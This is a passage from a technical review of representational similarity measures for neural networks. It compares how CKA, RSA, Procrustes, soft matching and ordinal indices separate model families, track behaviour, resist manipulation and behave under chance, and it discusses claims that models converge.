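Of the three scores, only the silhouette depends on a measure's scale. Halving every similarity in the example lowers the average silhouette from 0.52 to 0.17 but leaves d-prime at 2.4 and the area at 0.94. A measure can have a low silhouette because its similarities are all small, even if it orders the pairs well.

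### Scores and the role of strictness

| Measure | D-prime | Silhouette | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter measures separate model families better. Soft matching only pairs neurons, Procrustes also allows rotations, and linear predictivity allows any linear map. The researchers suggest that strict constraints filter out incidental variation but preserve the computational features that distinguish each family. A flexible map can predict one family's representations from another's, which hides the differences between them.

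This ranking is better supported at the bottom than at the top. Linear predictivity is last on all three scores, but soft matching and Procrustes have almost the same ROC-AUC. Strictness doesn't explain why RSA comes first, because RSA doesn't require individual neurons to match, yet it separates the families better than soft matching does.

The families also differ in size. The 14 supervised convolutional networks supply 91 of the 125 within-family pairs, so they dominate any score that pools the pairs. A family of four supplies six pairs, and each of its models appears in three of them.

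Wu and colleagues added more measures in a follow-up, revised in February 2026. Linear CKA had a d-prime of 3.91, close to RSA's, while PWCCA had 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. A shortage of inputs can't explain the low CCA scores, because the 50,000 images far outnumbered the neurons in each layer. The results were similar on three other image collections. In brain scans of four people, measures that preserve geometry or the responses of individual units also separated visual regions better than flexible mappings did.

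The follow-up also combines the measures using similarity network fusion, a method from genomics. For each measure, the method builds a network of links between models and identifies each model's five strongest links. It then repeatedly passes information between the networks, which strengthens links supported across several measures. The fused measure has a d-prime of 12.42, about three times the best score from a single measure.

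Part of this increase could come from sharpening the clusters rather than from better information about the models. In the example above, replacing every similarity above 0.65 with 1 and every other similarity with 0 raises d-prime from 2.4 to 3.2, even though it only discards information. ROC-AUC falls from 0.94 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues show that simple averaging of the measures doesn't produce the same gain, but averaging doesn't sharpen clusters this way, so applying the fusion procedure to a single measure would be a better control.

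### When strict measures separate poorly

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) used the same silhouette formula but found that soft matching separated groups poorly. They trained copies of a modified AlexNet from different seeds and treated each layer as a group, so a measure had to assign high similarity to the same layer in different copies and low similarity to different layers.

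Soft matching failed mainly because it gave low similarity to the same layer across seeds. At the other extreme, a flexible seven-layer network, trained to predict one copy's activations from another's, matched the same layers well but also made different layers look more alike. Some invented distances show how both can lower the silhouette:

| Mapping | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Silhouette |
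|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Intermediate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Very flexible | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The best mapping in this experiment accounted for the activation function, the non-linear step at the end of each layer. The activations of two copies were close to linearly related before this step and less so after it, but the relationship became more linear again at the input to the next layer's activation function. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the non-linear step, fitted a linear map, and applied the step again. This mapping predicted the other copy's activations better than ordinary linear regression, and it also separated the layers better.

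*Measuring the Measures* includes no two models that differ only in their seed. Soft matching's high score there is compatible with its low score here, because a measure can separate architectures well even if it gives low similarity to two networks that differ only in their seed.

### Agreement with behaviour

Another way to choose between measures is to compare the models' behavior. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues compared 19 vision models, including untrained versions of AlexNet, ResNet, a Vision Transformer and Swin. The study first appeared in 2024, and the results below are from the September 2025 revision.

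Each model's decisions came from a linear classifier trained on the activations of a late layer and applied to held-out images. The 20 datasets included sketches, silhouettes, distorted photographs, textures, flowers and faces. Nine behavioural measures then compared the decisions of each pair of models, based, for instance, on whether the two models confused the same classes or failed on the same images.

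This is more detailed than comparing accuracies, as Ding and colleagues did. One of the nine measures, Cohen's kappa, also corrects for agreement by chance. Two models that are each right on 90% of images would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of images if their errors were independent. If they actually agree in this sense on 91%, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.91 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.5 .$$

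Finally, Bo and colleagues averaged the behavioural measures and correlated this average with each representational measure across pairs of models. The table compares these correlations with the family-separation scores from the 2026 follow-up by Wu and colleagues.

| Measure | Separation of families (d-prime) | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.53 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | 0.66 |
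| Procrustes | 2.96 | 0.70 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 | 0.30 |
| CCA | 1.55 (PWCCA), 1.02 (SVCCA) | 0.22 (mean CCA) |

Both tests favour measures of overall geometry over linear predictivity and CCA, but the order of the top three is reversed. The first version of the study, with 17 datasets, gave the same order and similar correlations.

The conflict is clearer for soft matching, which was best at separating convolutional networks from Transformers, with an average d-prime of 1.61, but wasn't among the three measures that best matched behaviour. Transformers often have different layer widths, so Bo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 768 randomly chosen neurons from each model, and soft matching still separated the architectures.

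The correlations with behaviour may depend heavily on the untrained models. Even the weakest behavioural measure separated trained from untrained models with a d-prime of 1.68. For the same distinction, Procrustes reached 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. A measure could therefore correlate substantially with behaviour just by separating trained from untrained models. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on coarse distinctions. Repeating the analysis on trained models alone would show how well the measures track finer ones.

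CCA's low correlation is also weak evidence against CCA in general. Most of the layers had at least 2,048 neurons, but each trial with faces, for example, used 1,500 images, and the sketch dataset had only 800. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has more neurons than there are images, mean CCA can't distinguish full-rank representations unless one first reduces the number of dimensions.

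### Identifying a network that stands in for the brain

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they predict brain recordings and treat the best one as a model of how the brain works. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this reasoning by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew. If the method works, the candidate with that architecture should get the highest score.

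Han and colleagues used six architectures: AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, the recurrent network CORnet-S, a Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The target and the matching candidate came from different seeds, except for MLP-Mixer, where their weights were identical. They sampled 3,000 neurons from each target layer to imitate incomplete brain recordings but added no measurement noise, so the conditions were much easier than in a real experiment.

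Linear regression chose the correct architecture for most target layers but a wrong one for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, it matched ResNet18 to CORnet-S. A researcher relying on that result would wrongly conclude that the target had recurrent connections. CKA gave the correct architecture the highest score for every target tested, though some wrong candidates came close. Its margins improved when it used all the target's neurons.

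To measure such margins, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

$$\frac{\text{score of the correct model} - \text{mean score of the others}}{\text{score of the correct model} + \text{mean score of the others}} .$$

If the correct model scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. Because the index averages the incorrect models' scores, it can be positive even when one of them scores higher than the correct model. The index was higher in deeper layers, and higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for textures and noise. The textures and noise came from a set of 135 images, compared with about 3,000 in each of the other sets, so image type may not be the only cause of that difference.

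In practice, no candidate will have exactly the same architecture as the brain. Han and colleagues therefore tested whether the scores could at least distinguish convolution from attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 Transformers with three targets, leaving out the exact architecture of each target. The table shows how many target layers had no statistically significant difference between the two groups of candidates:

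| Target | CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 7 | 1 |

CKA did better than linear regression when the correct architecture was among the candidates, but here it failed to separate the groups in 15 layers, while linear regression failed in 10. Even where the average difference was significant, the scores of individual models often overlapped. A comparison between one convolutional network and one Transformer could therefore point to the wrong kind of architecture.

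Adding realistic noise does not remove the problem. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test with human judgements instead of brain recordings. The judgements came from an experiment in which people saw three images and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million of these choices by linearly transforming each model's representation. They then used one fitted model to generate artificial choices, about as variable as the human ones, and fitted all 20 models to the new data from scratch.

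The model that had generated the choices should have predicted them best. Guessing among the 20 candidates would identify it 5% of the time. The procedure did much better, but its accuracy levelled off below 80%, even with millions of artificial choices. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to changes in geometry caused by the linear transformation, and to the number of effective dimensions left after it.

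In the 2019 layer-matching test, Kornblith and colleagues fitted and scored linear regression and CCA on the same inputs, so these measures may have failed because of overfitting. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the later failures of linear regression, because both Han and colleagues and Avitan and Golan scored it on data not used for fitting.

### Whether different families should count as different

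A high family-separation score counts in a measure's favor only if the families represent images differently. If convolutional networks and Transformers arrived at nearly the same representation, an accurate measure would give them high similarity, which would lower d-prime. In the numerical example, raising all between-family similarities by 0.2 reduces d-prime from 2.4 to 0.5. The same change would count as an improvement on a test in which different networks should be similar.

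The behavioural results suggest this is a practical problem. The best of the nine behavioural measures at separating convolutional networks from Transformers had an average d-prime of only 0.61. The Transformers were more accurate overall, but the two groups made similar patterns of errors. If a measure should respond only to differences that affect behaviour, much of soft matching's sensitivity to architecture is a fault.

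However, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* showed, in experiments with three classes of transformation, that similar function often occurs without high representational similarity, although high representational similarity almost guarantees similar function. A measure that separates two model families that make the same errors may therefore have found a real difference in how they process images.

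A measure that separates convolutional networks from Vision Transformers may be detecting a difference that has little to do with how they process images. Thobani and colleagues found that recording activations before or after the activation function can change how similar two copies of a network appear. Many convolutional networks end in a ReLU, which leaves no negative activations, while Vision Transformers usually end in a normalisation step that allows them. A measure that matches individual neurons could partly separate the families by this difference. Recording each model before and after its last non-linear or normalisation step would test whether it does.

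Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the expected grouping rests on human intuition and that models from different families may converge. Their follow-up gives a reason to doubt the family labels. When they clustered the models by the fused measure on ImageNet, all the self-supervised models formed one group regardless of architecture, with self-supervised ResNets closer to self-supervised Transformers than to supervised ResNets. On CIFAR-10, the supervised models clustered as before but the self-supervised clusters changed, so the grouping also depends on the images.

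Grouping the same 35 models by training method instead of architecture would change which pairs count as within a family, and could change the ranking of the measures. Architecture labels make sense for a researcher trying to identify the architecture of an unknown model. They are a problem for someone studying whether different architectures learn the same representation, because scoring measures by how well they separate architectures partly assumes that the representations differ.

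## Changing the score without changing what the network does

The benchmarks described so far compare networks that differ in training, architecture or behaviour. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) instead start from one network and try to change its CKA scores as much as possible while keeping its behaviour nearly the same.

### Moving a subset of the inputs

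Their main tool is subset translation, which moves some of the inputs in a representation $X$ by the same distance $c$ in the same direction and leaves the rest where they are. Distances within each group stay the same.

Let $\rho$ be the share of inputs that stay in place and $v$ the direction of the move, as a vector of length one. After centring, the inputs that stayed have shifted by $-(1-\rho)cv$ and the others by $\rho cv$. When $c$ is large, these shifts swamp the original activations, and the table of inner products shows little except which group each input belongs to. CKA then depends on how strongly the original table already contained that division. Davari and colleagues prove that, as $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

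$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m_S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $m_S$ is the average original position of the inputs that stay, and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components. The participation ratio PR estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It is 1 if a single component carries all the variance and equals the number of neurons if all components carry equal amounts. The direction $v$ does not appear in the formula.

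In network A of the cats and dogs example, neuron 1 encodes species and neuron 2 encodes colour. Suppose that the two white animals move further down neuron 2, from −1 to $-1-c$:

| Distance moved | White animals on neuron 2 | CKA with the original | Accuracy of a species classifier on neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.86 | 100% |
| 4 | −5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| 10 | −11 | 0.35 | 100% |
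| Towards infinity | – | 0.24 | 100% |

The same classifier works with the same margin throughout because it doesn't use neuron 2. Moving the two cats instead, even infinitely far, would leave CKA at about 0.97, because most of the variation in the original table is already between species.

The theorem also applies when only one input is displaced. If that input has typical length among $n$ inputs, the limit of CKA is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}/(n-1)$, where PR is the participation ratio. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, CKA would approach 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs had not moved.

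### Tests on artificial data and on a trained network

Davari and colleagues first drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube, and another 10,000 from the same cube shifted by 1.1 along one axis. When they moved the second group in a random direction, linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and its formula gives a limit of about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell, except at the narrowest bandwidth, where it reflects only very local relationships.

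They consider the two representations similar because each group keeps its shape and the groups remain separate. But judged by distance, the original is close to a single cloud, because two random points are about 12.9 apart if they come from the same cube and 13.0 if they come from different cubes. After a move of 50, points from different cubes are about 52 apart.

The second test used the small convolutional network from the 2019 layer-matching test. Davari and colleagues took the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and fitted a linear classifier to them, with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the activations for one whole class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved activations fell to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier still classified more than 90% of the images correctly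 in both versions.

Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much further. In a rough calculation with 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, moving one input by 45 times the typical length of an input would lower CKA to about 0.7. The same move would lower normalised Bures similarity, the cosine underlying Procrustes distance, to about 0.9. Procrustes distance is therefore less sensitive to the outlier, but the cosine still approaches 0.01 as the input moves further away.

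### Training a network towards a chosen CKA map

A CKA map is a grid that shows the CKA between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers often use it to compare architectures. Davari and colleagues retrained networks to produce maps of their own choosing. The training objective had two parts. One penalised any change in the network's outputs, and the other penalised the difference between its CKA map and the target:

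$$L = L_{\text{outputs}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij} - M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\right).$$

They adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during training. If validation accuracy had fallen by more than a set tolerance, they lowered $\lambda$ to preserve the outputs. Otherwise they raised it to bring the map closer to the target. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after.

| Network | Change to the CKA map | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
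|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | First and last layer more similar | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| | All layers more similar | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| | All layers less similar | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Vision Transformer | First and last block more similar | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| | All blocks more similar | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| | All blocks less similar | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-34, twice the width | Imitates the standard width | 93.9% | 93.3% |
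| ResNet-34, four times the width | Imitates the standard width | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-34, five times the width | Imitates the standard width | 93.7% | 93.2% |

The maps are colour plots without printed values, but the changes are large. The first and last layers of the convolutional network went from dissimilar to strongly similar. The wide ResNets lost the patterns associated with their width, and their maps still resembled the narrow network's on medical images from a different dataset. Davari and colleagues also trained the convolutional network to produce maps shaped like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

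Raising CKA hurt performance less than lowering it did. The vision Transformer lost 3.5 points when its blocks were made less similar, and the convolutional network lost 4.2 points in one version with an RBF kernel, so the claim that behaviour hardly changes is weaker for those cases.

After the three linear-kernel changes to the convolutional network, average accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10C also stayed between 65.5% and 66.0%, close to the original 66.0%. Networks with similar average accuracy can still make different errors. The penalty on changed outputs makes a large disagreement unlikely, but measuring the share of identical predictions would have been a more direct check.

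In the network whose layers had all become more similar, a group of images from one class had moved far from the rest in the last layer, although the objective did not require this. The theorem suggests an explanation. If the same inputs move far away in two layers, their separation from the other inputs dominates both tables, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of how the other inputs are arranged. Translating a subset can therefore raise CKA as well as lower it.

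### Which published conclusions are affected

Davari and colleagues apply their results to several earlier conclusions. One is that early and late layers of a well-trained network have dissimilar representations, as Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2019 and a comparison of vision Transformers with convolutional networks reported in 2021. The retrained networks show that a network can be highly accurate without this difference. Another comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who found long runs of similar layers in very wide and deep networks and used them to explain how such networks differ from smaller ones.

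They also question using CKA to judge how useful a network's features are. They compared a network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between the first network and each of the others was high in the early layers, but the filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on those layers reached different accuracies. The difference in accuracy is better evidence than the difference in filters, because CKA compares activations rather than weights, and different filters can preserve much the same distances between images, especially so close to the input.

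Davari and colleagues say they don't want to cast doubt on CKA itself or on recent work that uses it, since the transformations they describe may never arise in many applications. They urge the most caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was produced, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet. They recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity the measure captures.

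### Counting comparisons instead of adding up distances

An extreme activation can dominate CKA because CKA adds up products of activations. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, avoid this by using only the order of distances. Their triplet similarity index (TSI) picks three inputs at random and asks whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The index is the share of triplets for which both networks give the same answer:

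$$\mathrm{TSI} = \Pr\left[\operatorname{sign}(d^X_{ij} - d^X_{ik}) = \operatorname{sign}(d^Y_{ij} - d^Y_{ik})\right].$$

For networks A and B, two of the three comparisons from each animal agree, so the index is 0.67. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 when ties are rare. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) is based on comparisons between two separate pairs, such as whether inputs 1 and 2 are closer together than inputs 3 and 4.

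TSI and QSI can differ sharply. Soares and colleagues describe four points on a line, for example at 0, 1, 10 and 12, and move the last one to 11. Every point still ranks the others in the same order, so TSI is 1, but QSI falls to 1/3 because the move creates exact ties between distances. If the last point moved to 11.1 instead, QSI would also be 1.

For small disturbances, both indices have a guaranteed minimum. If $u$ of $n$ inputs stay in place, every triplet made up of those inputs keeps its order, so TSI between the original and the altered representation is at least

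$$\frac{u(u-1)(u-2)}{n(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

With one displaced input out of 1,000, the minimum is 0.997 for TSI and 0.996 for QSI, however far the input moves.

In their experiments, Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the inputs, rather than a single one, each in its own random direction. They did this for 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and for a vision Transformer's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

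| Measure | Score as the 2% move further away |
|---|---|
| CKA | Falls to nearly 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, with dot products | Falls to nearly 0 |
| CKNNA, with dot products | Falls to nearly 0 |
| SVCCA and PWCCA | Decline noticeably, but much less |
| TSI and QSI | Stay close to their guaranteed minimums, 0.94 and 0.92 for 1,000 points |

Mutual nearest neighbours is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both representations, averaged over inputs. CKNNA is a form of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both representations.

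### Why dot products make neighbour measures fragile

Standard implementations of both neighbour measures pick nearest neighbours by largest dot product instead of smallest distance, so a distant outlier can count as a nearest neighbour. For an input at (1, 0), a neighbour at (1.1, 0) is 0.1 away and an outlier at (100, 100) is about 141 away, but their dot products with the input are 1.1 and 100. If the measures used distance, moving one input far away should barely change the score, because that input would only stop being a neighbour of the others.

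An outlier with very large activations has a large positive dot product with every input on its side of the origin, so it can appear in about half of the neighbour lists. Soares and colleagues confirmed this cause by repeating the test with Euclidean distance, and both neighbour measures stayed near 1.

They write that a single outlier can degrade the score disproportionately, but with ten neighbours per input, one outlier can take only one place in each list, which lowers the mutual nearest neighbours score by about 0.1 at most. The collapse in the experiment needs several outliers. With 20 outliers among 1,000 points, about ten on average lie on any given input's side of the origin, enough to fill most of its list.

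The ordinal indices also differ less from older measures than the comparison suggests. Soares and colleagues show that Kendall's tau between the two full lists of distances, adjusted for ties and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is a weighted average of TSI and QSI. With 1,000 inputs, QSI has 99.6% of the weight. Kendall's tau between those lists is one form of RSA and should resist outliers almost as well as QSI, but the experiments did not include RSA.

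### Optimising noise towards a high score

Cloos and colleagues raised the similarity score and checked what information the data gained, rather than changing the score while preserving behaviour. They adjusted random noise step by step to resemble brain recordings. As they did so, they measured how well linear regression could recover each principal component of the recordings from the artificial data, and how well a classifier could identify task variables, such as the direction of a monkey's reach.

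The largest component appeared first in the artificial data under every measure. Smaller components appeared much later under CKA than under angular Procrustes, which converts the angle between two aligned representations into a score from 0 to 1. In a simple dataset with two components of equal variance, both appeared at about the same time. The weaker the second component was, the higher the CKA and linear regression scores rose before the artificial data contained it.

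Suppose an artificial dataset reproduces network A's species pattern perfectly and contains nothing about colour. Its CKA with network A is 0.97, but its angular Procrustes score is only 0.70. A researcher who saw only the CKA score could easily assume that the dataset also contained information about colour.

Cloos and colleagues also looked for the score at which the artificial data held most of the task information. They set the threshold at 90% of the way from chance to a classifier's accuracy on the recordings. For one set of recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the score needed to reach this threshold ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across the six measures. For angular Procrustes, a score above 0.5 was enough in that dataset, but a similar experiment on another brain area required more than 0.8. A score of 0.7 could therefore be good in one study and poor in another that used the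 same measure.

They then replaced the recordings with random numbers whose components had the same variances. The components appeared at nearly the same scores as before, so their order depends mainly on how the variance is distributed and hardly at all on what the neurons encode.

A further experiment optimised two scores at once to find which combinations are possible. For one dataset, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter test of the claim that a model resembles a brain.

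Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which components appear depends on the optimisation method as well as the measure. A network trained on the task could reach the same CKA score differently and still encode the task variables. The experiment shows only that a high score doesn't guarantee that a network encodes them.

### Whether a change in geometry should change the score

A defender of CKA can reply that it measures geometry, and that subset translation changes geometry. In the cats and dogs example, colour starts as the weaker pattern but ends up much stronger than the other. A score of 1 would hide this change in the distances between the animals. Someone interested only in behaviour could compare the networks' outputs instead of their representations.

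Davari and colleagues argue that the translation does not affect the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move. This is much like the argument for invariance to invertible linear maps, and Kornblith and colleagues' objection to that argument, that scale affects learning, applies here too. Moving the white animals by 10 raises the weight of the colour pattern from 4 to 144. Before the move, a gradient step of size 0.05 shrinks an error in predicting colour to 0.8 of its size. After the move, the same step multiplies the error by −6.2, so training diverges. The move does not affect the existing species classifier, but it would greatly affect the training of a new classifier on the representation.

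Soares and colleagues take the defender's side on this point. They criticise neighbour measures for failing to notice when a whole cluster moves. In a version of their example, three tight clusters lie at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 10), and the third moves to (100, 10). Neighbour measures can still give a score of 1, because every input keeps its neighbours. Yet the same three linear rules identify the clusters before and after the move:

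- the first cluster satisfies $x/100 + y/10 < 0.5$;
- the second satisfies $x/100 - y/10 > 0.5$;
- the third satisfies $y > 5$.

By the standard of Davari and colleagues, the two representations should therefore count as similar, but Soares and colleagues want a measure to distinguish them. CKA distinguishes them, with a score of about 0.25.

The defence is much weaker for a single outlier. The geometry has changed for only one input in 10,000, yet a score near 0 suggests that almost nothing of the original is left. For a researcher who wants to describe typical inputs, this is a flaw in the measure. Using dot products to find neighbours is a similar flaw, which Euclidean distance largely fixes. Ordinal indices limit the influence of outliers, but they barely distinguish an input that has moved 100 times the average distance from one that has moved 10,000 times as far. That difference can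 matter. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues traced the runs of similar layers in large networks to a few dominant inputs with shared characteristics, which an index that plays down outliers might have hidden.

The retraining experiments mostly show that we can't infer from a CKA map that a network needs runs of similar layers to be accurate. A retrained network does have different activations, and its new CKA map describes them correctly. The experiments are also consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' observation that large networks tend to develop these runs under ordinary training. Similarly, a high CKA with brain recordings doesn't establish that a model encodes what the brain encodes, since the score can be high before the relevant components are present.

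The distinction matters less when someone has a motive to manipulate the score. *AttnDiff*, for example, uses CKA to help determine whether one language model derives from another. A developer who wanted to disguise a copy could try to shift the representations of some inputs in a direction that later layers ignore. The CKA score would accurately reflect the changed geometry, but the investigator would wrongly conclude that the models were unrelated.

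## Scores for unrelated representations and the dispute over converging models

The standard CKA formula can give a high score to two unrelated representations, even when nobody has altered a network. A simple test is to compare two matrices of independent random numbers, for which a similarity measure should return a score near zero.

### The score that chance produces

Suppose two networks each have $p$ neurons, and all their activations on $n$ inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each network has a table of inner products between its activations for every pair of inputs. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables. Each diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, which is a sum of $p$ squared activations, so it is close to $p$ in both tables. The $n$ diagonal entries therefore add about $np^2$ to the numerator.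 The off-diagonal products cancel on average because the signs in one table are unrelated to those in the other.

The denominator depends on the sum of squared entries in each table. The diagonal again contributes about $np^2$. The $n(n-1)$ other entries have a mean square of $p$, and squares cannot cancel, so they add about $n^2p$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{n+p} .$$

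| Inputs | CKA of random data, 768 neurons | CKA of random data, 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

For layers with $p_1$ and $p_2$ neurons, the corresponding value is about $\sqrt{p_1/(n+p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2/(n+p_2)}$. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a nearly identical formula and tests the effect with 1,024 inputs. It compares a random matrix of 1,024 columns with others of between 10 and 250,000 columns. As the number of columns increases, the formula's value rises from 0.07 to 0.71, although the matrices are unrelated.

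Real layers usually concentrate their variance in a few directions, which lowers the chance score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact baseline for any two representations. If one shuffles the inputs of one network at random, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. With 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25 in both layers, this is only 0.025, however many neurons the layers have.

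In the cats and dogs example, both participation ratios are $20^2/272 \approx 1.47$, so the baseline, which is the average CKA for random pairings of the animals, is 1.47/3 = 0.49. The actual CKA is slightly lower, at 0.47.

### Removing the bias from CKA

The whole chance score in the Gaussian example comes from comparing each input with itself. Debiased CKA therefore sets the diagonals of both tables to zero. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the resulting tables and $k_i$ and $l_i$ their row sums. The sum of products then becomes

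$$H(K,L) = \sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} + \frac{\left(\sum_i k_i\right)\left(\sum_i l_i\right)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i ,$$

and debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The last two terms of $H$ centre the tables without restoring the diagonals. The score can now be negative.

For the cats and dogs, the off-diagonal products add up to 28, and every row sum is −5. This gives $H(K,L) = 28 + 400/6 - 100 \approx -5.3$ and $H(K,K) = H(L,L) = 172 + 400/6 - 100 \approx 138.7$. Debiased CKA is therefore −0.04, compared with 0.47 for the standard version. Shi and colleagues prove that the average of debiased CKA over random pairings is exactly zero.

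Murphy and colleagues showed how much this correction matters for brain recordings, where the number of measurements often exceeds the number of images. They compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain scans (fMRI) and magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG). As a control, they shuffled the recordings, pairing each image with the response to a different image.

Standard CKA increased through the layers of both classifiers even after shuffling. For MEG, the correct and shuffled orders gave equal scores. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data, and showed a small positive similarity for fMRI but none for MEG. A researcher using standard CKA without the shuffled control could have reported a relationship between the classifiers and the MEG recordings that the debiased score does not support.

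Debiasing over inputs leaves another error when researchers record only some of the neurons. As Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance*, $H(K,K)$ also includes comparisons of each neuron with itself, which inflate the denominator and lower CKA. They prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased, and analyse a related distance whose square has an unbiased estimator. This error is less serious for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every neuron in a layer.

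### Different measures called CKA

Published implementations of CKA sometimes differ. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined five code repositories and used 12 names to distinguish the versions they found. The versions differ in the kernel, the estimator of the sum of products, and whether the code returns a similarity or converts it to an angle.

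The linear versions already disagree on the cats and dogs:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 |
| Centre the tables, then ignore their diagonals | 0.16 |
| Debiased | −0.04 |
| Standard, converted to an angle | 61.9° |

Converting a score to an angle changes the scale but not the ranking of pairs. The other differences can also change the ranking. Cloos, Yang and Cueva compared the versions on 100 pairs of artificial datasets, made by adding increasing amounts of noise to random data, and found that no simple rescaling converts one version into another. A CKA of 0.4 in one study may therefore not be comparable with 0.4 in another, so a paper needs to state which estimator it used.

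### The claim that models converge

Chance scores matter most when they change with the quantity under study, which in recent work is model size. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with images and text as different shadows of the same world.

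Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should narrow the possibilities. Larger models are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses may capture different information, which could limit convergence. Touch, for instance, conveys shape but not colour.

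Huh and colleagues mainly measured neighbour overlap, using mutual nearest neighbours with ten neighbours per input. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision with language, they used images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image–caption pair, they counted how many of the nearest images in the vision model belonged to the same pairs as the nearest captions in the language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

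The overlap is small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report 0.135 for one pair of models on the same 1,024 image–caption pairs, which is between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Even the better models are far from agreement, so the evidence for convergence is mainly the upward trend.

### Calibrating scores against shuffled pairs

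*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can appear more similar for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

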